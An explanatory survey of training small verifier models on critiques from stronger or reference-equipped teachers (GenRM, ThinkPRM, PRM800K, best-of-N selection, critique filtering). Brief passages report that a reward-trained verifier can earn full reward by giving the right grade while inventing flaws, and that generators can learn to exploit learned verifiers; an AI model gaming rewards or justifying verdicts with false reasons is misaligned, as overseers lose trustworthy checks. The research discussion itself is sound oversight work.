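# Training smaller verifiers on critiques written by stronger or tool-using language models

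## What is a verifier, and why train one on another model's critiques?

A verifier is a model that judges whether an answer, or a single step in an answer, is correct. Most verifiers today are large language models that check the work of other language models, called generators. The work may be a solution to a mathematics problem, a proof, a program or a reply to a user. Verifiers have two main uses. A system can draft several answers to a question and return the one its verifier rates highest, and a developer can use the verifier's ratings as the reward when training a generator.

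A verifier has to learn from answers that have already been judged. In early work, people judged the answers, or a program compared each final answer with a known one. Many research groups now use another model's judgements. This model, the *teacher*, writes a critique of each answer, giving reasons and ending with a verdict. A *student*, usually a smaller model, learns to write similar critiques.

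### One wrong solution and three kinds of verdict

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, print a word problem of the kind teachers set in grade school. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but he saves 20% by bundling them. How much does he save by cancelling cable? A language model's answer, slightly condensed, ran like this:

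1. Tim pays 60 dollars for cable.
2. The bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars.
3. With Netflix, he pays 10 + 8 = 18 dollars.
4. He saves 60 − 18 = 42 dollars.

The arithmetic on every line is right, but the solution doesn't account for the word "each". The two services together cost 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after it, so Tim saves 34 dollars.

A *scoring verifier* (also "discriminative verifier" or "outcome reward model") takes a problem and a solution and returns the estimated probability that the solution is correct. To build one, developers typically add an output to a language model that produces a number *r* between 0 and 1, then train the model on solutions with outcome labels, which mark whether the final answer is right. The loss is −log *r* for a right solution and −log(1 − *r*) for a wrong one, so confident mistakes are penalized most. The scoring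 verifier in this example gave Tim's solution 0.999.

A *process reward model* scores every step. A good one might give the four steps 0.99, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 (invented figures), which places the mistake in step 2. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiply the step scores to get a score for the whole solution, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct.

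Steps 3 and 4 each follow from the line before, so whether they should score badly depends on the labelling convention. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, mark every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first mistake. A cheaper method uses no human labellers. A generator finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes the label. If three out of five attempts succeed, as in an example from Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, the label is 0.6. This label measures whether the solution can still reach the right answer from that step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct.

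A verifier's test results can depend on the convention for what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a step verifier to flag the first step that lacks justification, whereas ProcessBench, a common test made of human-labelled solutions, counts such a gap as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. The paper attributes most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference. It doesn't test this explanation directly, and its only evidence is that the number of flags that came too early according to ProcessBench's labels rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over one training run.

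A *generative verifier* writes a critique before it gives its verdict. Zhang and colleagues' verifier checked the solution to Tim's problem step by step, marked the bundle line as incorrect, calculated 20 × 0.8 = 16, and ended with "No". A generative verifier can also give a score, which is the probability it assigns to "Yes" at the end, averaged over several critiques. Here the score was 0.0015. The critique lets a reader check the reasons for the verdict. This example was picked by the method's inventors, so it can't show how often the verifier catches such errors. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) combines critiques with step scoring, so the critique gives a verdict on each step.

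Written critiques take a lot of computation. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the computation needed to check 32 solutions to a competition problem. Scoring the solutions took about 2% as much computation as generating them. Writing one critique of each took over 50% more than generating them, and nearly 76 times as much as scoring. Part of the gap between critiquing and scoring comes from model size, since the verifier that scored solutions had 1.5 billion parameters and the one that wrote critiques had 32 billion.

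### Best-of-N

The standard way to put a verifier to work is *best-of-N*: draw N solutions from the generator, score each one, and return the answer of the highest scorer. If $r(s_i)$ is the score of solution $s_i$, the system picks

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s_i} r(s_i).$$

In the weighted form, solutions that share a final answer pool their scores, and the answer with the largest total wins:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r(s_i).$$

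Suppose a generator tries Tim's problem five times.

| Solution | Answer (dollars) | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 0.8 |
| B | 34 | 0.7 |
| C | 42 | 0.9 |
| D | 42 | 0.2 |
| E | 42 | 0.1 |

A plain majority vote returns 42, by three votes to two. Best-of-N also returns 42, because the verifier's score for solution C is badly wrong. The weighted form returns 34, with a total score of 1.5 against 1.2 for 42.

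Montgomery and colleagues saw the same ordering on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their generator got 51.9% of the problems right with one attempt each. With 32 attempts per problem, best-of-N reached 60.8%, a majority vote without a verifier reached 66.6%, and the weighted vote reached 68.8%. Relying on a weak verifier alone can therefore do worse than a majority vote without one. With a better verifier, the vote may add little. Lightman and colleagues found that weighting gave no noticeable gain over choosing the top-scoring solution. The weighted vote also needs final answers that a program can match, so it can't be used to compare proofs.

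More attempts do not always help. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced a test set of problems like Tim's, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. Their explanation is that a large enough pool will contain wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. And if no solution in the pool is right, even a perfect verifier can't select a correct one.

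### How a verifier learns

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing language model on examples of the text it should produce. For an input $x$ and a target text $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which means that it raises the probability of each target token given the ones before it. For a generative verifier, $x$ is a problem with a proposed solution and $y$ is a critique with its verdict. The loss covers every token of the critique, so a student gets as much encouragement to copy a false reason as a true one.

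*Reinforcement learning* needs no target text. The model writes its own critiques, a rule or another model gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at the same input, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof verifier this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts had graded each proof $s$ = 0, 0.5 or 1, and a critique in the right format that ended in grade $s'$ received a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$. Shao and colleagues point out that, because this reward doesn't depend on the critique's reasons, a verifier can get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade and inventing the flaws.

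*Distillation* means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. With verifiers this usually amounts to supervised fine-tuning on critiques that the teacher wrote.

### Where human labels run out

Outcome labels take little work to produce when a problem has one known answer, and Cobbe and colleagues relied on them alone. But a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had people read solutions with correct final answers. The readers found reasoning mistakes in 12.4% of those from the best generator trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. The 12.4% figure is noisy. It falls to 2.1% if two raters had to agree on the mistake and rises to 22.8% if one was enough. Outcome labels of this kind also can't be made for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

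Step labels avoid the problem, but for a long time only people could supply them. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, later released PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. Their labellers, who had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of screening questions to qualify, marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where "neutral" covered steps that were valid but led nowhere. To make the labels more useful, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current verifier rated highly, since the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection appeared to make labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions. The resulting process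 reward model, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems.

Solutions to harder problems take longer to label. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired mathematicians to check leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems. The mathematicians took over 500 hours to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, nobody can label the many thousands of attempts that a generator makes during reinforcement learning.

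Paying for more human review would not fully solve this, because people also miss mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked paid contractors to review code written by a language model. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They still caught far fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to write critiques, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. The bugs were not meant to be easy for models either, since whoever inserted one was supposed to confirm that a model critic missed it at least once in three tries. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap to the contractors' shorter reviews, their limited knowledge of particular software libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs. They acknowledge that better reviewers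 surely exist. The models also reported bugs that were not there, and contractors working with CriticGPT did so less often than the models alone.

Results like these explain why the method interests researchers who study *scalable oversight*, the problem of how a weak human or model can reliably supervise a stronger system (*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, 2026). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. If a capable model's critiques can stand in for an expert's, checking might keep pace with the models that generate the answers. Shao and colleagues report that this happened in their own project, where automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. If the critiques are systematically wrong, however, the student will probably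 be wrong in the same way on every answer it checks.

### Models as labellers

Lightman and colleagues had already trained small verifiers on a larger model's judgements, though only on labels without explanations. Human labels cost too much for the controlled comparisons they wanted, so they used their large process reward model to label training data for small ones, whose base models were pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. They counted a step as wrong if the large model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, and set this threshold low because the model tended to label steps favourably. At every data size, small verifiers trained on these step labels beat those trained on final-answer checks. Training on a single right-or-wrong label for the whole solution also worked better when the label came from the large model, which could catch solutions that reached the right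 answer by luck.

Judges began to give reasons for their verdicts when researchers trained them on text from GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest model. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wanted to replace GPT-4 as a grader of long answers because it was closed, changed without notice, and was expensive. By their estimate, grading 16 models on 1,000 items could cost over 2,000 dollars. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 scoring rubrics from 50 hand-made ones, then 20,000 instructions, then 100,000 responses, each with a critique and a score from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model, on this data. On 45 rubrics, the fine-tuned model's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with those of human graders, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. In both training and use, the model sees a reference answer that deserves full marks, so this result is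 weak evidence of how well it would judge without one.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues brought model-written critiques to mathematical verifiers, where a known answer can expose a wrong verdict.

### What "stronger" means

Three different advantages can make a teacher "stronger" than its student, and a teacher may have more than one of them.

The teacher may simply be a larger or more capable model, as GPT-4 was for Prometheus. On the olympiad solution steps in *Hard2Verify*, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, where guessing gives 50%, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 65.3%. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers fail mainly because they mark nearly every step correct. A student could learn a lot from GPT-5's critiques, though these figures suggest it would also learn some mistakes.

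The teacher may instead have tools that let it run code, search for evidence, or call a proof checker. *LeanPRM* takes its step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The method translates each step of an ordinary solution into Lean and labels the step "correct" if Lean accepts it. Lean checks the translated step rather than predicting whether it is correct, but the translation can fail even when the mathematics is sound. In one of the paper's examples, a step uses a true fact about the divisibility of $x^m - y^m$, but Lean rejects the line because it cites the library's lemma in the wrong form, and the method labels the step a misapplied theorem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes a programmed check from a learned verifier, which only predicts correctness and which a generator can therefore learn to exploit. By that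 argument, a student trained by a tool-using teacher lacks the certainty of the tool's checks.

A teacher may also have seen the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave their teacher a correct reference solution to use when writing critiques, because a model that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time and may give worthless reasons. Such a *privileged teacher* need not be larger than its student. GPT-4 was also privileged when it wrote the training data for Prometheus, because its prompts specified the score that each response and critique had to match. The human labellers were privileged too. Those who worked for Lightman and colleagues saw the correct final answers, and those who worked for Uesato and colleagues saw full reference solutions.

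Of the three advantages, some of a larger model's skill can be transferred to the student's parameters through training. The other two, tool output and an answer key, are available to the student at inference time only if whoever runs it supplies them.

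## How are a stronger model's critiques turned into training data?

Most projects that train a verifier on a teacher's critiques go through the same five stages:

1. Collect problems with known answers or step labels.
2. Have a generator attempt each problem several times, so that the pool holds both right and wrong solutions.
3. Have the teacher critique each solution and end with a verdict.
4. Throw out the critiques that fail a test, usually because a verdict disagrees with a known label.
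5. Fine-tune the student on the rest.

*Rejection sampling* means drawing many critiques and keeping only those that pass a test. The test normally needs a known answer or label, although *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a way to make training data without one.

### The loss and the score

For a problem with its proposed solution $x$, a critique with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_T$ and a final verdict $v$, the fine-tuning loss splits into two parts:

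$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) \;-\; \log p(v \mid x, c).$$

Training on labels alone keeps only the last term and drops $c$ from it. A critique can easily run to a thousand tokens, so nearly all the terms are for the reasons and only one is for the verdict on the solution. Filtering critiques by their final verdict therefore leaves nearly all of what the student will copy unchecked.

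In use, Zhang and colleagues score a solution by the student's probability of "Yes", averaged over $K$ critiques:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, c^{(i)}),$$

where $c^{(i)}$ is the student's $i$-th critique. They usually set $K$ to 32. Khalifa and colleagues use $p(\text{Yes}) / (p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No}))$ in place of $p(\text{Yes})$, so that any probability on other words drops out.

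One example shows why averaging over critiques helps. A solution to a competition problem simplifies $-1 + 3(x-8)/2$ to $3x/2 - 23/2$, when the correct result is $3x/2 - 13$. A scoring verifier rated this solution 0.827. The generative verifier's average score was 0.438, and Zhang and colleagues present this as a caught mistake. But 0.438 is almost exactly 14/32, the average that would result if 14 critiques ended in a near-certain "Yes" and 18 in a near-certain "No". If that is what happened, a single critique would have accepted the wrong solution about 44% of the time.

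### GenRM: critiques written beside a reference solution

For their 2024 method, GenRM, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a mid-sized Google model, write 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 grade-school math problems. They kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. They then prompted Gemini to act as a mathematics teacher and grade each solution against an "expected answer", which was any model-written solution that reached the right result. Before fine-tuning, they removed the expected answer from the input, because the model being trained would not have one when it graded new solutions.

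For each step, the students' critiques still contain a line headed "Expected Answer", which the students now fill in themselves. In effect, they work out what the step should have been and compare that with the actual step.

The filter kept a critique only if its verdict matched that of a program that compared final answers. Such programs parse some answers incorrectly, and some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the team also dropped all critiques of a solution unless more than half of them agreed with the program.

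Filtering critiques by their final verdicts can let false reasons through. In another of the printed examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it, and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. The solution adds the hours correctly, 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and reports 12% instead of 20%. The trained student's critique explains this mistake correctly and ends in "No". But it also marks the addition as incorrect, saying that the 90 minutes should first be converted to 1.5 hours, which the solution had already done. A filter on final verdicts would keep a critique like this one, and a student trained on it would learn the false objection along with the true one.

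The students were Gemma models, small open models from Google with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Gemini alone solved 73% of the grade-school test problems. Accuracy rose to 93.4% when the 9-billion-parameter student chose among 16 of Gemini's solutions. On harder competition problems, which the student had never trained on, its choices raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. The student needed about 5 solutions per competition problem to match a scoring verifier with 32.

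GenRM also compares training on critiques with training on labels alone fairly cleanly, by training a second version of the student to answer "Yes" or "No" at once, with no critique. This version did about as well as the scoring verifier, or slightly better. The larger gains came only with critiques, so they can't be due to the switch from a numerical output to a word. On mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the critique-writing student led the scoring verifier by only 0.5 points at elementary level but by 3.5 points in abstract algebra. Most of these results use 32 critiques per solution, which takes computation that the scoring verifier doesn't need, though a single critique was enough to beat the scoring verifier on college mathematics.

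Students' performance depended on the quality of the critiques. Students did better when Gemini had seen a reference solution, and better still when trained on several critiques of each solution, perhaps because the errors in different critiques partly cancel out. For two simple tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, a program could write flawless critiques. A student trained on those critiques chose solutions almost as well as a perfect verifier would have, even on word lists longer than those it had trained on.

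Gemini wrote both the solutions and the critiques, so its advantage as a critic was access to the reference, not being a stronger model. Without the reference, and with the same number of critiques per solution, Gemini was a worse judge than the much smaller students trained on its critiques.

### ThinkPRM: 1,000 critiques that match human step labels

GenRM's critiques were a few hundred tokens long, and its filter did not use the verdicts on individual steps. Khalifa and colleagues changed both the critique length and the filter in their verifier, ThinkPRM. Their teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, trained to write out a long line of thought before it answers. The problems and solutions came from PRM800K, where people had already labelled every step.

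The prompt told QwQ to critique each step, mark it "correct" or "incorrect", and stop at the first incorrect one. QwQ wrote four critiques of each solution, some of which broke off partway. A critique entered the training set if

- a program could read its verdict on each step,
- every one of those verdicts matched the human label,
- it was at most 4,096 tokens long.

The team stopped at 1,000 critiques, 514 of which cover solutions that contain a mistake. Even so, 92.3% of the 8,099 step verdicts are "correct", because most steps in a flawed solution are sound. The critiques average 1,037 tokens. In one of the shorter critiques, QwQ checks a solution that finds the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet in seven short steps. It approves each step in a sentence or two, then concludes that the solution is correct.

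Four student models were trained on this set. Three were Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that the company DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1. The fourth was QwQ itself. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained scoring verifiers from the same 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter base models on all of PRM800K, using 712,000 step labels and no critiques. ThinkPRM's training set contains about 8,000 labels, but the method needs somewhat more than that because the filter also used labels to reject the critiques that failed.

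### Results against verifiers trained on labels alone

The two hardest parts of ProcessBench come from the olympiad-level collections OlympiadBench and OmniMath. On these parts, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat the scoring verifier built on the same model. Khalifa and colleagues also prompted ThinkPRM to recheck its own critiques on 200 of the OmniMath solutions, with phrases such as "Let me double check". It then scored 15 points higher than the scoring verifier in F1, a 0-to-100 measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

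In best-of-N on 100 competition problems, ThinkPRM matched or beat the scoring verifier at every number of solutions, and it also led on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A second test used the verifier during generation, in *guided beam search*. The generator proposes several next steps, the verifier scores each partial solution, and only the best ones continue. Here the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat its scoring counterpart and scored more than 7 points higher than the best of the larger verifiers from other groups. Averaging four critiques added over 5 more points. In best-of-N with the larger student, going from four critiques to eight improved results little.

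ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it also beat the scoring verifier in other subjects, by 8 points on 86 doctoral-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. These tests are small, so the physics gap amounts to about seven questions, and the scoring verifier's accuracy fell sharply when the pool grew to 32 solutions. ThinkPRM's lead also seems to depend on difficulty, since it was concentrated on the harder problems in both mathematics and physics.

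All these comparisons give both verifiers the same number of solutions, but not the same amount of computation. Khalifa and colleagues did compare ThinkPRM with majority voting without a verifier at equal computation. The two performed about equally on a small compute budget, and ThinkPRM outperformed majority voting as the budget grew.

ThinkPRM's ProcessBench figures are not comparable with most others because Khalifa and colleagues measured only whether the verifier judged the whole solution correctly. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the benchmark's own measure also requires the verifier to identify the earliest wrong step, or conclude that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. A verifier that rejects a flawed solution but picks the wrong step as the first error gets credit only under Khalifa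 and colleagues' measure.

Results in *GPRM* (2026) at first seem to favour critiques heavily on the stricter measure. Five scoring verifiers with 7 billion parameters average between 31.5 and 42.1. The verifier from *R-PRM*, which learned from critiques that stronger models had written using a limited set of labels, averages 65.2. Further training on preferences between its own critiques, with no new labels, raised its average to 70.4. GenPRM-7B, which also writes critiques, averages 74.3.

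But most of those scoring verifiers are old. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports ProcessBench scores averaging about 73 for a newer one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This model's training data included many labels from language-model judges, but it writes no critiques. It scores 8 points higher than GenPRM-7B on grade-school problems and 5 to 8 points lower on the two olympiad-level sets. So with enough good labels, a scoring verifier can roughly match a critique writer of the same size overall. Critiques seem to be worth the extra computation on hard problems, which is consistent with ThinkPRM's results.

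The two kinds of verifier also make different mistakes. On PRMBench, a test of step verdicts, Agrawal and colleagues obtained these results:

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (scores only) | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 |
| ThinkPRM-7B (critiques) | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B (critiques) | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 |

ThinkPRM's overall score is slightly lower than the scoring verifier's, but it lets fewer wrong steps through. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this matters more than the overall score suggests. Suppose a generator is right with probability $p$, and a verifier that answers only yes or no accepts every right solution and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. As the number of solutions grows, the chance that best-of-N returns a right one approaches

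$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, a verifier that accepts 69% of wrong solutions cannot exceed 59% accuracy, however many solutions it checks, while one that accepts 49% can reach 67%. A verifier that rejects some right solutions but never accepts a wrong one has no such ceiling, though it needs more attempts. The rates in the table are for single steps rather than whole solutions, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

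Agrawal and colleagues attribute lenient verdicts partly to training data in which most steps are correct, such as PRM800K, where 73.1% are. ThinkPRM is the less lenient verifier even though its training set is more imbalanced, so imbalance can't fully explain leniency, at least for students that write out their reasons.

### Better checking or fewer unusable outputs?

When Khalifa and colleagues prompted the untrained models to act as verifiers, many outputs lacked a verdict that a program could read. Some critiques repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. In others, the model tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. One model, reviewing a 16-step solution about a continued fraction, concluded that step 6 was wrong. It then tried to calculate the fraction's value, got two different results, and alternated between them without ever giving a usable verdict.

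Training greatly reduced such failures in three of the four students, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better checking. These are the F1 scores on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, with the share of unusable outputs in brackets. Guessing scores 39.1.

| Student | Untrained, asked for yes or no | Untrained, asked for the first wrong step | Trained on 1,000 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
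| 1.5 billion | 5.0 (51.4%) | not tested | 76.3 (1.4%) |
| 7 billion | 44.8 (18.2%) | not tested | 73.4 (1.1%) |
| 14 billion | 72.8 (13.3%) | 77.7 (17.0%) | 87.3 (2.3%) |
| 32 billion (QwQ) | 50.6 (7.9%) | 65.4 (18.3%) | 73.1 (15.1%) |

The smallest model gained over 70 points, but it started 34 points below random guessing, so nearly half of its gain may reflect learning to do the task at all. The rest must involve telling right solutions from wrong ones.

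For the 14-billion-parameter student, unusable outputs fell by 11 percentage points and F1 rose by 14.5 points. On OmniMath, unusable outputs fell by 16 points and F1 rose by 18. These changes are close enough that much of the student's gain could come from finishing more of its critiques. F1 isn't the percentage of correct verdicts, though, so subtracting one change from the other wouldn't show how much. That would require scores on the usable outputs alone, and the published tables give only combined scores.

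QwQ gained over 22 points with training even though its share of unusable outputs on OlympiadBench rose from 7.9% to 15.1%, so something besides readability must have improved.

Part of the apparent gain from training may be due to the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues used the yes-or-no prompt as their baseline because they found it worked best overall. But when they asked the untrained models to look for the first wrong step and then give a verdict, both models they tried did better, and QwQ gained almost 15 points. Compared with this better prompt, training added about 8 points for QwQ on OlympiadBench and 4 on OmniMath, and 9 to 10 points for the 14-billion-parameter student on each. About 17% of the untrained student's outputs were still unusable under that prompt, so much of its remaining gain may come from more readable outputs.

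This hardly matters to a developer who needs a working verifier, since a verifier that never gives a verdict is useless. But it does affect what we can conclude from the result about distillation. A thousand critiques clearly taught these models to check every step, stop, and state a verdict. There is much less evidence that the critiques taught the larger students to find mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

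### The teacher was not always stronger

QwQ improved by training on its own critiques, without a stronger teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student was already a better verifier than QwQ before training on QwQ's critiques, scoring 72.8 to QwQ's 50.6 with one prompt and 77.7 to 65.4 with the other. Its skill at checking mathematics came from earlier training, including DeepSeek's distillation of R1.

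QwQ's critiques were not especially good before filtering. Khalifa and colleagues tested QwQ on ProcessBench with the prompt that had produced the training data, which asks for a verdict on every step. It scored 40.1 on OlympiadBench and 36.6 on OmniMath, where guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7. QwQ probably did better on the training problems, since most problems in PRM800K are easier than ProcessBench's olympiad problems. Still, much of the training data's quality seems to have come from using human labels to select the critiques worth learning from.

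A test of the filter supports the same conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues extended the pipeline to all of PRM800K and collected 65,000 critiques whose step verdicts matched the human labels. They also collected 128,000 critiques with a looser filter like GenRM's, which checked only whether the critique's verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the solution's final answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on the smaller, stricter set was clearly the better verifier.

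The looser filter seems to have let in critiques with the right conclusion and wrong reasons. But the strict set may also contain shorter and easier solutions, because a critique of a long solution has more chances to disagree with a label. If the teacher matched the labels on 95% of steps (an invented figure), with each step independent of the others, 77% of critiques of five-step solutions would pass the strict filter, but only 36% of critiques of twenty-step ones. Nobody has tested how much this difference contributes. The strict filter doesn't guarantee correct reasons either, since it checks only about eight verdicts in a critique of a thousand tokens.

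The labels can also be generated automatically. Khalifa and colleagues matched 1,000 critiques against automatic step labels, which record how often a generator reaches the right answer from a given step. With these labels, the 1.5-billion-parameter student did about as well on ProcessBench as it did with human labels.

Students trained on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000 chose better solutions to competition mathematics problems, the kind the critiques covered, but did worse on tasks outside mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the decline to the shift in the training data. ThinkPRM may have done well on physics and code partly because 1,000 examples were enough to teach the format without narrowing what the base model could already do.

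### Extreme scores and early verdicts

ThinkPRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to using word probabilities as scores, since a language model usually puts nearly all its probability on either "yes" or "no". By the final question, the critique has already marked each step as correct or incorrect, so little is left to decide. The score therefore reflects the critique's verdict, not how doubtful the case was. GenRM's score of 0.2498 for the wrong solution about Carol's song suggests the same pattern, because it is almost exactly 8/32, the average if 8 of 32 critiques scored near 1 and the rest near 0.

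For best-of-N, this means that many solutions can end up nearly tied at the top, so tiny score differences determine which one is selected. Averaging the scores from several critiques helps separate them. If each score is close to 0 or 1, averaging four can produce five distinct levels and averaging 32 can produce 33, but each extra level requires another critique.

Once ThinkPRM has marked a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later steps incorrect even when they are right. Khalifa and colleagues call this "step label interference" and attribute it to the way language models generate each word based on the words before it. The training data may make it worse. Because the prompt told QwQ to stop at the first mistake, the critiques of the 514 flawed solutions contain only 625 "incorrect" verdicts in total, and critiques average about 8.1 verdicts for solutions that average 9.5 steps.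 The students were therefore probably trained on few critiques that mark one step wrong and then approve a later one.

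## How can wrong critiques be kept out of the training data?

A filter that compares only final verdicts with labels also keeps critiques that were right by luck. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 critiques, of which 600 are soundly reasoned and 400 are guesses between "correct" and "incorrect". About half the guesses will match the label, so the filter keeps about 200 of them along with the 600 sound critiques, and a quarter of the training data is guesswork.

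Now suppose every solution has five steps with known labels, and a critique must match all five. A guess passes with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, so about 12 of the 400 get through, or 2% of what remains. With $s$ sound critiques, $g$ guesses and $k$ verdicts to check, the share of guesses in the filtered data is

$$\frac{g/2^k}{s + g/2^k}.$$

This assumes that the labels are right, that sound critiques always pass, and that a right verdict on a step comes with a right reason. The most important assumption is that guesses at different steps are independent. A teacher that can't follow a solution may well approve every step. If all 400 guessed critiques approve every step, and half of the solutions contain no mistake, 200 of them pass the five-step test and the share is back to a quarter. In ThinkPRM's training set, 486 of the 1,000 critiques cover solutions without a mistake, and a teacher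 could have passed the filter on all 486 by approving every step. Checking steps still helps, as ThinkPRM's comparison of a strict and a loose filter suggested, but probably by much less than the formula implies.

### How often are the reasons wrong?

The best measurements are of judges that compare two replies to a user and pick the better one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a judge's critique matched the human one when the judge picked the reply that people preferred. The critique was flawed in 26% of these cases for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family.

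When models solved mathematics problems, they almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this difference from the judges to the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has so many wrong answers that a guess is rarely right, while a guess between two replies is right half the time. Checking a mathematical solution is also a yes-or-no question, so a mathematical verifier is likely to have the judges' problem of reaching correct verdicts through invalid reasoning, even if the generator it checks does not.

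These percentages may be too high, because a critique counts as flawed if it doesn't share enough of the human critique's main arguments. A judge's critique could therefore count as flawed even if it describes a real fault that the person overlooked.

Some of the mismatches are clearly bad reasoning, though. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The human expert preferred reply B, noting that reply A never named the product, used hashtags, and exceeded 100 characters, while B's only fault was leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because B had a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", used emoji, and labelled its options clearly. It relied on the heading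 and never checked the actual length. None of its reasons matched the expert's four points. OpenAI's stronger o3 also chose B and found three of the four.

The two models picked the preferred reply about equally often across the whole test set, but o3-mini scored almost 50% lower on matching human reasons. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of those reasons.

Training on verdicts alone can make this worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a judge only for right choices, its agreement with human reasons declined. They then multiplied the reward for the choice by a score for the reasons, so a right choice with no matching reason earned nothing. Agreement rose from 25% to 37%, but this reward needs a human critique for every training example.

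Asking another model whether each critique is sound works poorly. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried it on 49 critiques that they had labelled themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged 24 of them correctly, about as many as chance would give, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36 correctly. When the same models were given a human critique of the same replies and measured how well the main arguments agreed, they got 42 and 45 right. The sample is small, but the improvement is large, especially for the weaker model. A model seems to check a critique far better when it has something to compare it with. The methods below differ mainly in what they use for that comparison when there is no human critique.

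### Re-judging old public data

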